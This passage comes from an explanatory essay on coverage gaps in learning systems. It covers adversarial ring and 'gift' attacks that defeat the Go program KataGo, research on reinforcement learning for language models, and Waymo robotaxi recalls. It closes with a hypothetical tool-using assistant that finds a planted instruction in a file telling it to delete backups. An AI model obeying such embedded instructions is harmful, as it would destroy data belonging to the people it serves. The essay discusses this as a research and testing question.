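| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, adversary from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, new adversary | 512 | 81% |
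| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, new adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

Repeated training provided some protection. The new adversary used less than 5% as much computation as the program it attacked, but it rarely won once that program searched further. Finding attacks took the defenders 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, so a way to generate varied attacks with less computation might help a good deal.

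The variants differ mainly in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it. A person who understands one can defend against the others about as easily, but KataGo seems to need examples of each kind. The transformer loses too, so the older network design can't be the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is a cause, because playing an opponent with identical strengths and habits may discourage exploration.

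In the gift attack, which uses no ring, KataGo gives up two stones for no good reason, apparently predicting that it can capture one back. But the rules forbid the recapture because it would repeat an earlier board position, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo had trained with this rule, and one of its inputs marks the moves that the rule makes illegal. A likely explanation is that similar shapes come up fairly often in ordinary games but the rule almost never matters there, so KataGo trained on very few positions where the shape and the rule together decided the game.

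In August 2026, KataGo's developers switched its self-play to transformers, which they describe as stronger and more efficient than the earlier networks. They don't report any tests against cyclic attacks in their update log to mid-September. Tseng and colleagues' transformer was also vulnerable to these attacks, so the change of design alone is no reason to expect that the weakness has gone.

### Average strength and exposure to attack

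Suppose a program wins every ordinary game but loses 97% of games in which a large ring appears. If rings appear in one game in 1,000, the program loses about 0.1% of its games, and hardly anyone notices. But an opponent who can produce a ring every time will beat the same program in 97% of games. By making the dangerous positions 1,000 times as common, this opponent increases the numerator of the concentrability coefficient.

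A rating from ordinary games doesn't measure how vulnerable a program is to attack. KataGo's public ratings come from more than two million games between its own networks, which share much of their training and probably many of their mistakes. Outside use wasn't a sufficient test either, since enthusiasts and professionals had analysed games with KataGo since 2019, yet Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weaknesses they found. A better security test is to give someone the time and computing power to search for positions that defeat the program, and report how much effort the search took.

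A player can steer a Go program toward favorable positions without making it commit a bizarre mistake. In *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*, 권 (2026) reported that Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, lost the first game of a July 2026 match against KataGo and won the next two. Shin had a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin opened the second game with the flying dagger to fill much of the board early. That left KataGo less room to catch up, and Shin won by 4.5 points. The result shows a person choosing positions where a superhuman program's skill counts for less, though given those advantages it doesn't show that Shin is the stronger player.

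### What Go leaves out

AlphaGo Zero could learn without human games partly because a good move in Go, unlike giving way on the road, doesn't depend on custom. Its success is therefore weak evidence that agents can learn cooperative tasks without human data.

Mistakes in Go also do no damage. Once developers knew about rings of stones, KataGo could lose as many practice games involving them as it needed. A robot can practise breaking things this way only if its simulator models breakage accurately.

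In most open environments, no opponent is looking for the agent's worst state. A dangerous situation that comes up by chance once in 1,000 trips will cause far fewer failures than one an adversary seeks out, so the adversary's 97% win rate is not a forecast of accident rates. Wang and colleagues' adversary also practised against a frozen copy of its target. Developers can make this harder by repeatedly changing a system or limiting access to it. This protection is incomplete, because the expert who learned the attack from game records beat other programs without such access.

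In another respect, Go makes the problem look smaller than it is. Every position that defeated KataGo was a new arrangement of black and white stones, and its network can represent any such arrangement. But on a road, an agent can meet something it has no way to represent, as in Ramakrishnan and colleagues' ambulance example.

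## Language-model experiments: human examples and the model's own attempts

A Go program can start learning from random moves because one of two random players still wins. A language model that started from random text would almost never write a working program or a correct proof, so reinforcement learning would have almost no successes to strengthen. Developers therefore nearly always start by training the model on human writing, and researchers disagree about how far this limits what it can learn later.

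Language models write in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) defines the state as the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and an action as the choice of the next token. When the model works as an agent, the state also includes whatever its tools return, such as a web page or an error message, and researchers often count a whole command or click as one action.

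In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of mostly human writing. This is behaviour cloning on a very large scale, and the people who wrote the text are the guides. The resulting *base model* gives some answers a high probability and others almost none. When reinforcement learning begins, the model mostly tries the answers that pretraining made likely.

### The argument for an "era of experience"

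David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, think developers rely too heavily on human data. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that models have nearly used up the human data in mathematics, coding and science that could still improve a strong agent. New theorems and inventions aren't in that data.

They also argue that an agent trained to imitate human reasoning inherits the mistakes in that reasoning. An agent trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People moved past each way of thinking by testing it against the world. An agent that can't do this becomes, in their words, an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

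An agent also can't learn a strategy that a human expert underrates if the expert scores its suggestions before anyone has tried them. Silver and Sutton prefer *grounded* rewards, which measure what happens after the agent acts, such as a student's exam results or the strength of a new material.

The historical example is a good argument against learning only from human data, but a weaker one against starting with it, because the scientists who overturned those beliefs had grown up with them. One of Silver and Sutton's own examples, AlphaProof, started with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million more by itself. This DeepMind program reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

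People also choose what grounded rewards measure. A tutoring agent rewarded for exam results gets no reward for teaching what the exam leaves out. Silver and Sutton suggest adjusting the reward when users show concern, but this fixes only the gaps that users notice. Silver and Sutton accept that agents acting alone for long periods would give people fewer chances to intervene, and that the agents' reasoning might be harder to interpret. But they also expect such agents to adapt when circumstances change, and they think the time needed for real-world experiments may slow self-improvement.

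Both have since started companies. Silver's was worth $5 billion by September 2026, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026). It plans to use no pretraining or human data, according to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by its investor Sequoia Capital. Sutton wants to build an AI that learns in real time, according to *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026).

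### DeepSeek's model without reasoning examples

The Chinese company DeepSeek tested a milder version of the idea with R1-Zero, a model described in its report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Developers normally train a base model on worked examples of human reasoning before they use reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's researchers started with an ordinary base model but skipped that stage because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning "may limit model exploration".

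Training repeated four steps:

1. The model writes 16 answers to a question in mathematics, coding or logic.
2. Software checks each one, for example by comparing it with the known solution or running the code on tests. It also rewards the model for putting its reasoning and its answer in the right places.
3. Each answer receives a score relative to the others, A = (r − mean) / standard deviation, where r is its reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the 16 rewards.
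4. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and the reward depends only on correctness. Each correct answer scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that question.

During reinforcement learning, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average for human competitors. Its answers also became longer, and it checked its work and tried other approaches more often. This training included no human examples of such behavior, but the pretraining data probably contained plenty of human reasoning. A model can therefore improve in this way without a special set of human examples, though it may still need human writing.

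R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For its successor, R1, DeepSeek therefore began by collecting thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational, more human style and training the base model on them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history, cites performance as another reason for this step, since a model that started from such examples did better than R1-Zero.

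DeepSeek also rewarded R1 for the share of its words that were in the intended language. This slightly reduced R1's performance, but people preferred the result. The designers discouraged some ways of reasoning that worked so that people could follow what the model wrote.

### Trying alternatives at an expert's states

Software can check an agent's answer to a mathematics problem and reward it if correct, but many tasks have no such automatic reward. For example, a website may accept a form without showing whether each field was right. Developers therefore train many agents to copy expert runs, so during training these agents never see the results of their own mistakes.

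In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let an agent learn what its actions lead to without needing a reward. At each state in an expert's run, the agent proposes several actions the expert did not take. The software carries out each one and records what follows, such as an error message or a new page. The researchers turn these records into training data in two ways.

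In *implicit world modelling*, the model learns to predict the next state s′ from the state s and the action a, by minimising

L = −Σ log p(s′ | s, a)

over all the recorded attempts. On a flight-booking site, for example, it learns that an impossible date produces an error message. It then learns to copy the expert as usual, starting from the same network.

In *self-reflection*, the model compares the result of the expert's action with the results of the alternatives and writes an explanation of why the expert's action was better. It then trains on the explanation together with the expert's action. For example, if a shopper has $20 to spend and the expert picked a $15 blue shirt, the model might explain that a $30 red one matches the requested colour but is over budget.

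Zhang and colleagues tested three models on eight kinds of task. Both methods beat plain copying for every model on every kind of task. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's success rates on two of the tasks. ALFWorld consists of household chores described in text. The unfamiliar tool tasks involve missing functions, missing information or very long histories.

| Test | Copying only | With world modelling | With self-reflection |
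|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, familiar | 80.5% | 85.9% | 85.2% |
| ALFWorld, unfamiliar | 63.3% | 78.1% | 72.7% |
| Tool use, familiar | 16.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Tool use, unfamiliar | 6.7% | 7.6% | 8.0% |

On ALFWorld, the copying agent scored 17 points lower on unfamiliar tasks than on familiar ones, while the agent with world modelling scored only 8 points lower. This model also had the largest gain from world modelling on unfamiliar tasks. The other two models gained 3 to 7 points on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks. On unfamiliar tool tasks, the 8-billion-parameter model still failed more than nine times in ten.

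Seeing the results of alternative actions seems to matter for self-reflection. When the model explained the expert's actions without trying any alternatives, its success on WebShop, a shopping task, fell from 47.3% to 25.0%. With self-reflection, it rose to 58.2%. The extra experience also replaced some human demonstrations, since a WebShop agent with one-eighth of them did better than a copying agent with all of them.

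The agent still explores from the expert's states, taking a single step off the expert's path and recording what it finds. It may learn that a wrong click leads to an unhelpful page, but the data don't include an expert action for getting back, which DAgger would have asked the expert to provide.

Self-reflection also assumes that the expert's action was better. It worked best with two to four alternatives per state, partly because a larger set sometimes included another action that would have succeeded, and the model then had to explain why that action was worse than the expert's. An agent trained this way can learn why an expert avoids an action, but it is unlikely to learn that the expert was wrong to avoid it.

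The software must also be able to return to the same state before trying each alternative. This is easy in a simulator, but on a live booking site, trying an alternative might buy a ticket, and the software may not be able to undo the purchase.

Zhang and colleagues then added reinforcement learning on three tasks with checkable rewards. After this training, agents that had tried alternatives to the expert's actions performed better than those that had only copied the expert. Reinforcement learning that started from the untrained model was unstable and did worst on every task. On WebShop, the untrained models had succeeded at most 0.8% of the time, so there were almost no successes to reinforce. On ALFWorld they had succeeded 9 to 25% of the time, so a lack of early successes probably doesn't fully explain the poor results.

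### How rare an answer can be

If a model gives a correct answer with probability p, it needs 1/p attempts on average to produce one. With p = 0.001, that means 1,000 attempts. A group of 16 attempts, like DeepSeek's, would contain a correct answer only 1.6% of the time.

The *coverage* of a base model is how readily it produces good answers. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures it as the average of 1/p over questions, where p is the model's chance of answering a question correctly. Since 1/p is the expected number of attempts needed to get a correct answer, lower is better. The average depends heavily on the hardest questions. If a model answers one question correctly half the time and another once in 1,000 attempts, its average success rate is about 25%, but the average number of attempts needed is 501. Like the concentrability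 coefficient, this measure can be infinite, which happens if the model has no chance of answering some question correctly.

In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) show that a model trained by next-token prediction tends to inherit the coverage of its pretraining data. Their result assumes that the data includes good answers. They also found that a model's coverage can get worse during pretraining while its average prediction still improves, so a developer who watches only the prediction error could miss the decline.

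Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) asked whether cleverer exploration could make up for poor coverage. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, they count the answers that a learner draws from the model separately from those it has graded. A learner that chooses carefully can manage with few grades even when coverage is poor. But the number of answers it has to draw is, in the worst case, at least of the order of

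min{C, exp(R/β)},

where C is the largest ratio between the probability that the best policy gives an answer and the probability that the base model gives it. R is the maximum reward, and β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the base model. When the penalty is weak, C decides the matter. If the best policy gives some proof half the time and the base model gives it once in 100,000 attempts, C is at least 50,000.

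The theorem covers learners that can obtain answers only by drawing them from the model. Foster and colleagues also show that, under further assumptions, a learner that explores token by token can avoid much of this difficulty. Such a learner needs each next token to be reasonably likely, which is a much weaker requirement than the whole answer being likely. For example, an answer that takes 20 steps, each with a 50% chance, comes up only about once in a million attempts.

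Clay and colleagues tested the effect of rarity by training models to produce one film quotation. A model earned a reward only if it produced the whole quotation. They also made a "primed" version of each model by first fine-tuning it on the quotation. The table shows how often each model produced the quotation before and after reinforcement learning.

| Model | Ordinary, before | Ordinary, after | Primed, before | Primed, after |
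|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | 28.75% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.96% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 42.8% | 100.0% |

The largest model learned nothing without priming, because it never produced the quotation and so never received a reward. After priming it learned perfectly, so its size and design hadn't prevented it from learning.

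Partial credit can get around this. Clay and colleagues gave another model one AIME problem, which it solved 3.9% of the time. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the correct final answer raised this to 10.2%. When a separate model also gave it credit for reaching any of five intermediate results, success rose to 92.2%, and some solutions took a different route from the reference solution.

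But the researchers designed this reward for a single problem whose solution, including those five results, they already knew. The human guidance therefore came through the grading instead of the examples. Partial credit also failed in one version of the experiment, where fine-tuning had suppressed the correct answer. The model relearned many of the intermediate steps but never gave the right answer in 128 attempts.

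### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

These experiments bear on a dispute about whether reinforcement learning teaches language models anything new or only makes them more likely to do what they could already do. Both sides rely on pass@k, the measure of success within k attempts that *Beyond Validation Loss* applied to robot policies. Researchers usually estimate it by making n attempts, counting the c successes, and calculating

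pass@k = 1 − (n − c choose k) / (n choose k).

The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n are all failures.

Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 5% of the time. Its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@64 is about 96%. After training, it always solves eight of them and never solves the other two, so both figures are 80%. The trained model is far more useful to someone who asks once, but it can no longer solve two problems that the base model would solve given enough attempts.

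*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes evidence on both sides. Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that trained models did much better than their base models on a single attempt, but the base models often caught up when given enough attempts. Zhao and colleagues varied the pretraining data and found that reinforcement learning mostly amplified patterns the data had already established.

On the other side, Yuan and colleagues taught models two operations separately, then used reinforcement learning to teach them to combine the two. Bansal and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to partly pretrained models, which improved the models' success both on the first attempt and over many attempts. When they first fine-tuned the models on examples, as developers usually do, reinforcement learning tended to narrow the range of answers. This partly supports DeepSeek's suspicion about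 human examples.

Qu's own experiments suggest that both sides can be right, depending on what the base model can already do. The models had to transform a five-digit string with a sequence of two to four operations, each of which either moved the first digit to the end or added three to it. The models first learned to do each operation almost perfectly on its own. Some then saw 100 or 300 examples of combined operations. The table shows the results for Qwen3-1.7B on new problems.

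| Combined examples seen | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | pass@64 before | pass@64 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 6.4% | 45.2% | 18.0% | 48.2% |
| 300 | 75.1% | 98.8% | 89.3% | 100% |

With no combined examples, the model knew both operations but never combined them correctly, so it earned no reward. With 100 examples, reinforcement learning greatly increased the share of problems it could solve in 64 attempts. With 300, it could already solve most of them before reinforcement learning, which mainly made it more reliable. One of the other two models learned even without combined examples. Before reinforcement learning, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 practice problems at least once in 64 attempts, which was apparently enough for it to start learning.

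Part of the dispute is over what "possible" means. A language model normally gives every text some probability, so strictly speaking, reinforcement learning never makes an impossible answer possible. But an answer that would take a trillion attempts is unobtainable in practice, and a method that makes it obtainable has added something useful. A high pass@k can also overstate a base model's knowledge, because lucky guesses count as successes. If the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, 64 random guesses will include the right one about 6% of the time.

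### Rewards that contain no information

A rise in pass@64 doesn't show what caused it. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, investigated the cause of such gains in agents that learn by predicting what their actions will do. On ALFWorld, they rewarded one group of agents for predictions that resembled the true next observation, a second for predictions that resembled an observation from an unrelated moment, and a third by coin flip.

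| Reward | Success, one attempt | Success within 64 attempts | Predictions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 11.5% | 56.2% | 45.8% |
| True observation | 37.3% | 83.9% | 57.0% |
| Unrelated observation | 34.6% | 83.2% | 27.3% |
| Coin toss | 30.4% | 87.2% | 52.8% |

Feedback decided by coin tosses widened coverage as much as accurate feedback did. Accurate feedback helped mostly on the first attempt. The agents trained on unrelated observations got better at acting in the world even though they became much worse at predicting it.

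The untrained agent failed to carry out an action on 63% of its steps and spent about a quarter of its steps in loops. All three kinds of training reduced the failed steps to 20% or less and nearly ended the loops. So at least some of the wider coverage probably comes from the agent giving valid commands and not repeating itself, rather than from new knowledge of household chores.

This casts some doubt on the explanation for why implicit world modelling works in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, since part of its benefit might also come from extra training of almost any kind. But Che and colleagues tested different training methods, so Zhang and colleagues would need to run the same check on theirs to find out.

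Random rewards aren't a dependable way to widen coverage. When Clay and colleagues used them to train the model OLMo 3 on 100 mathematics problems, its score on a school mathematics test fell from 86% to about 32%, while its other abilities stayed nearly intact. Training it the same way on 10,000 varied prompts made it much worse at everything they measured. A different model, already strong in mathematics, improved after random rewards on a narrow set of problems. They argue that random rewards on narrow material strengthen whatever the model already tends to do, which helps only if that is usually right.

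### Training that destroys coverage

Even accurate rewards can make the best answers rarer. Huang and colleagues prove this for REINFORCE, a basic method of reinforcement learning from which DeepSeek's method descends. In its simplest form, each answer y has an adjustable score that determines its probability π(y), and each training step changes the score by

α × π(y) × (r(y) − average reward),

where r(y) is the reward for the answer and α is the learning rate. Common answers therefore change faster than rare ones.

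Suppose a model gives the best answer, worth 1, 10% of the time and a decent answer, worth 0.9, 60% of the time. The other 30% is spread over a great many wrong answers, each very rare and worth nothing. The average reward is 0.64. After one step with α = 1, the decent answer has risen to 63.5% and the best has fallen to 9.4%, because the decent answer's score grew more than four times as much. The average reward has risen to about 0.67, so a developer watching only the average would not notice that the best answer had become less likely.

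Huang and colleagues construct a case in which this goes much further. The base model gives the best answer at least one time in six. The average reward rises throughout the first phase of training, but the best answer becomes exponentially rare. Its probability shrinks roughly like e^(−c/√ε), where ε is how close to the maximum reward the developer wants to get and c is a constant. With c = 1 and ε = 0.01, that is about one attempt in 22,000. The best answer then hardly affects training, and recovery takes an exponentially large number of steps. They call this *coverage collapse*.

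A penalty for moving away from the base model doesn't stop the best answer from disappearing. The penalty has to be weak enough to let the model improve, and at that strength it has little effect until the best answer is almost gone. Huang and colleagues recommend penalising the model for moving away from a recent copy of itself, and replacing the copy regularly. The penalty can then be strong, because the model has to move only a short way between replacements. They prove that this preserves coverage in a simplified kind of model. DeepSeek had already replaced its copy every 400 steps when it trained R1-Zero and R1.

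Coverage collapse resembles the mistake of the maze agent that settles for a small reward near the entrance, but that agent could have avoided its mistake by trying the other corridor. In Huang and colleagues' proof, the learner uses the exact average effect of every possible answer, so unlucky attempts do not cause the collapse. If the starting model and the rewards are fixed, designers can repair the gap in coverage only by changing the training method.

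## Deployed systems: robotaxi recalls and assistants in unfamiliar settings

Researchers can look for the cause of a gap by retraining the model with one thing changed, but outsiders can't retrain a commercial product, so they have to infer the cause from its failures. Robotaxis are among the easier systems to study this way because their makers report safety defects to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

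Much of the 2026 record concerns Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company. A *recall* here means a change to the software or to where the cars may drive. Waymo owns the cars and makes the change itself. The number of vehicles in a recall includes every car that uses the affected software, whether or not it made an error.

The table's spring and summer figures come from Waymo's own accounts in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The November vehicle count comes from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Rivers adds that both November recalls appear to cover the whole fleet.

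| Recall | Vehicles | What some cars did | Events described | Repair at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 3,791 | Slowed for floodwater but drove on | 1 | Limits on where and when cars drive |
| June | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones | 13 | Software update and new operating procedures |
| November, closed lanes | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | 11 | No freeway driving; permanent fix in development |
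| November, hand signals | 4,488 | Failed to stay stopped for an officer | 1 collision | Software update |

### Floodwater that the car had detected

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. The same day, Waymo changed its maps and weather rules to keep cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely.

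Careful drivers turn back at deep water or avoid the road. Recordings of ordinary driving therefore probably include few cars stopping at the water's edge and almost none going in, which would be consistent with a coverage gap. But the car detected a sign of danger, so this was not a complete blind spot. It slowed down when it should have stopped. Either a network trained on too few examples or a hand-written rule that treated possible flooding only as a reason to slow down could cause that mistake.

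The car had detected the water, so a rule to stop and ask for help might have been enough, even if the car had no method for crossing it.

### Closed ramps and coned-off lanes

Waymo began offering public freeway rides in November 2025, according to Knutsson's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*. The June filing describes 13 entries into construction zones on three days the following spring. In Phoenix, one car drove past ramp closure signs on 11 April, and five did so on 19 April. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes on 18 May. A passenger in one of them told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out" as it approached the merging lanes. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* reports no injuries or deaths from these events.

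Drivers who obey closure signs don't enter closed sections, so recordings of normal driving should contain few views from inside them. They should contain many more examples of drivers passing a closed ramp and continuing on the main road. An agent that learned to copy those drivers would stay out without needing to know what was inside. A shortage of recordings from inside closed sections therefore can't by itself explain why the cars went in, although it could explain poor driving once they were there.

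According to Waymo's filing, the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Training on more pictures of cones and signs might correct the first fault, but it would do little for a car that recognised the cones and treated driving between them as the lesser danger. The designers would have to change how that car weighs one hazard against another.

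Outsiders can't tell how much each fault contributed. Waymo left the cause description blank in both its flood and construction filings, and its training mix is not public. Its system also combines learned networks with engineered parts such as maps and operating rules. A perception error, a bad rule or too few training examples could each send a car through the same gap between cones.

The June repair addressed both faults. NHTSA lists better recognition of construction zones, higher priority for avoiding them, and lower speed when a car detects that it may be inside one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a zone. The lower speed and remote help limit the harm if recognition fails again and a car enters a zone.

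### The return of the closed-lane failures

Waymo began installing the new software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June. By 29 June, every affected car capable of driverless operation had the update.

The problem had returned by autumn. Rivers reports eight events involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. The Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 on 5 November. The next day, a car tried to overtake police who were deliberately slowing traffic on another freeway and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

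Waymo changed its software on 6 November to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes. Wilkins (2026) points out in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that on three occasions on 9 November, the cars still drove into lanes that workers had marked with cones.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the department cited repeated entries into active construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. Waymo then stopped freeway driving in its other markets. It had already halted freeway driving in California once in 2026, according to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the state's restriction will stay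 in place until Waymo corrects the problems.

### An officer who disappears from view

Waymo filed its two November recalls on the same day. The recall over hand signals followed a collision at an intersection, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A car had followed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked the officer. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall.

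Officers direct traffic much less often than traffic lights do, and cases where the officer disappears from view partway through are even less common, so recordings may have held very few examples. But more recordings would help only if the agent could remember what it had seen. If a policy chooses its action from the current camera image alone, an intersection with a hidden officer looks the same as one with no officer, just as an ambulance looked like any other traffic to Ramakrishnan and colleagues' imagined driving agent. The designers could fix this by giving the policy a memory of recent images, or by adding a rule that an instruction to stop remains in force until someone cancels it. It is not known whether Waymo's system failed for this reason.

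### School buses and an earlier repair

A problem with school buses also persisted after an update. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers cars that stopped for a school bus but set off again while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo had installed a fix by 17 November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix had worked. Most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo installed it, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

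That shows the update left a substantial problem in place, but the update didn't necessarily make the cars worse. The period after it was long, and a growing fleet would encounter more buses.

A lack of examples is also a less convincing explanation here than for floods. School buses are common on American roads and drivers routinely wait for them, so recordings of careful driving should include many correct stops. The filing mentions features that Waymo designed to avoid holding up priority vehicles. Such a feature could conflict with the duty to keep waiting, and more demonstrations would not necessarily fix that.

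### Few crashes and repeated failures

Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure Rivers cites alongside the November recalls. Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reports that the company also claims twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. These are Waymo's own comparisons, and even if they are right, its cars could still have a serious weakness at closed lanes.

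Suppose a fleet drives 10 million miles, passes 1,000 lane closures and enters 11 of them. That is only one entry every 909,000 miles, but it is 1.1% of closures, an alarming rate for anyone working behind the cones. If none of the entries leads to a collision, as in the autumn events, they don't add to the crash rate. A crash rate is a good measure of the harm the cars have done on the roads they have used, but it doesn't measure how they behave in one uncommon situation.

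For that, a regulator would need to know how many closures the cars had passed correctly. Without this number, nobody can tell whether the 11 entries came from cars that nearly always handle closures correctly or often get them wrong.

Mistakes can also cluster because every car runs much the same software. Seven cars made the same kind of mistake in the Bay Area on one day. Human drivers differ more, so a confusing set of cones may mislead only some of them. The shared software helps once engineers find a fix, since thousands of cars can receive it within two weeks.

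### Whether a patch covers the example or the class

Repair after deployment usually follows a cycle:

1. An incident reveals a failure.
2. The company keeps its cars away from similar situations.
3. Engineers reproduce the failure from recordings, on a closed course or in simulation, and change the software.
4. The company tests the change and gradually lifts the restriction.

Waymo's filings document the restrictions and the updates, but not what data or simulations the engineers used in between.

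The second step protects the public immediately, but a fleet that stays off freeways meets no freeway closures, so ordinary service can't provide new examples or show whether a repair works. Engineers can generate closures in simulation, as Wu and colleagues did for their self-play drivers, but they may leave out the arrangement of cones that causes the next failure.

Waymo went through at least part of this cycle three times. After the Phoenix events in April, it restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. In May, cars entered closures through cones instead of past ramp signs. The June update addressed recognition and priorities more broadly, but cars entered closed lanes again in October, and three more did so after the 6 November change.

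One explanation is that each repair covered the closures engineers had seen but missed others that a person would consider very similar. KataGo's first defence against ring attacks failed in the same way, though there an opponent was searching for attacks it didn't cover.

We can't confirm this explanation from the number of events alone. Suppose the cars met 1,000 closures in spring and entered 13, then met 10,000 in autumn and entered 11. The rate would have fallen from 1.3% to 0.11%, so the June repair would have fixed most of these cases, but not all. If they met 1,000 closures in both periods, the repair would hardly have helped. Some of the later failures may also have involved cars outside the June recall, which covered only Waymo's fifth-generation system, while the November recall covered the fifth and sixth.

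A better test would use closures that weren't used to design the repair, with different cones, signs, lighting and road layouts. It would also need many closures, because cars that wrongly enter one in 1,000 would still have about a 5% chance of handling 3,000 in a row correctly. A few weeks on the road without a mistake are therefore weak evidence that a repair has worked.

### Assistants that learned safe behaviour in conversation

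A language-model assistant can face a similar change of setting when its developers give it tools. Suppose they train it for safety mostly on ordinary conversations in which a person asks for something harmful and the assistant declines. They then let it manage a company's files. Twenty steps into a harmless task, it opens a document containing an instruction to delete the backups. No conversation in its safety training closely resembled this situation.

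The assistant may still refuse, because networks often generalise well beyond their data. But its good behaviour in conversation doesn't show that it will. Mistakes also matter more when the assistant can run commands, since a person can ignore a bad answer, while a command to delete files takes effect at once.

Zhang and colleagues' copying agent did much worse on unfamiliar tool-using tasks than on familiar ones, which gives some reason for concern. But that test measured competence, and safe behaviour might carry over to unfamiliar tasks better or worse than competence does.

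Developers could measure whether an assistant refuses less often when using tools by giving it the same harmful request in a conversation and in the middle of a tool-using task. If it refused 98% of the time in the first case and 70% in the second, conversation-based training might explain the gap, but so might the second task being longer and the request being harder to notice. To test the cause, developers could train two copies on the same number of safety examples, one with conversations only and the other with some tool-using tasks mixed in. If the second copy refused more often when using tools, the mix of examples would be at least part of the cause. Developers would then need to test that copy with tools that were absent from its training, since it might have learned to refuse only in the kinds of task it had practised.
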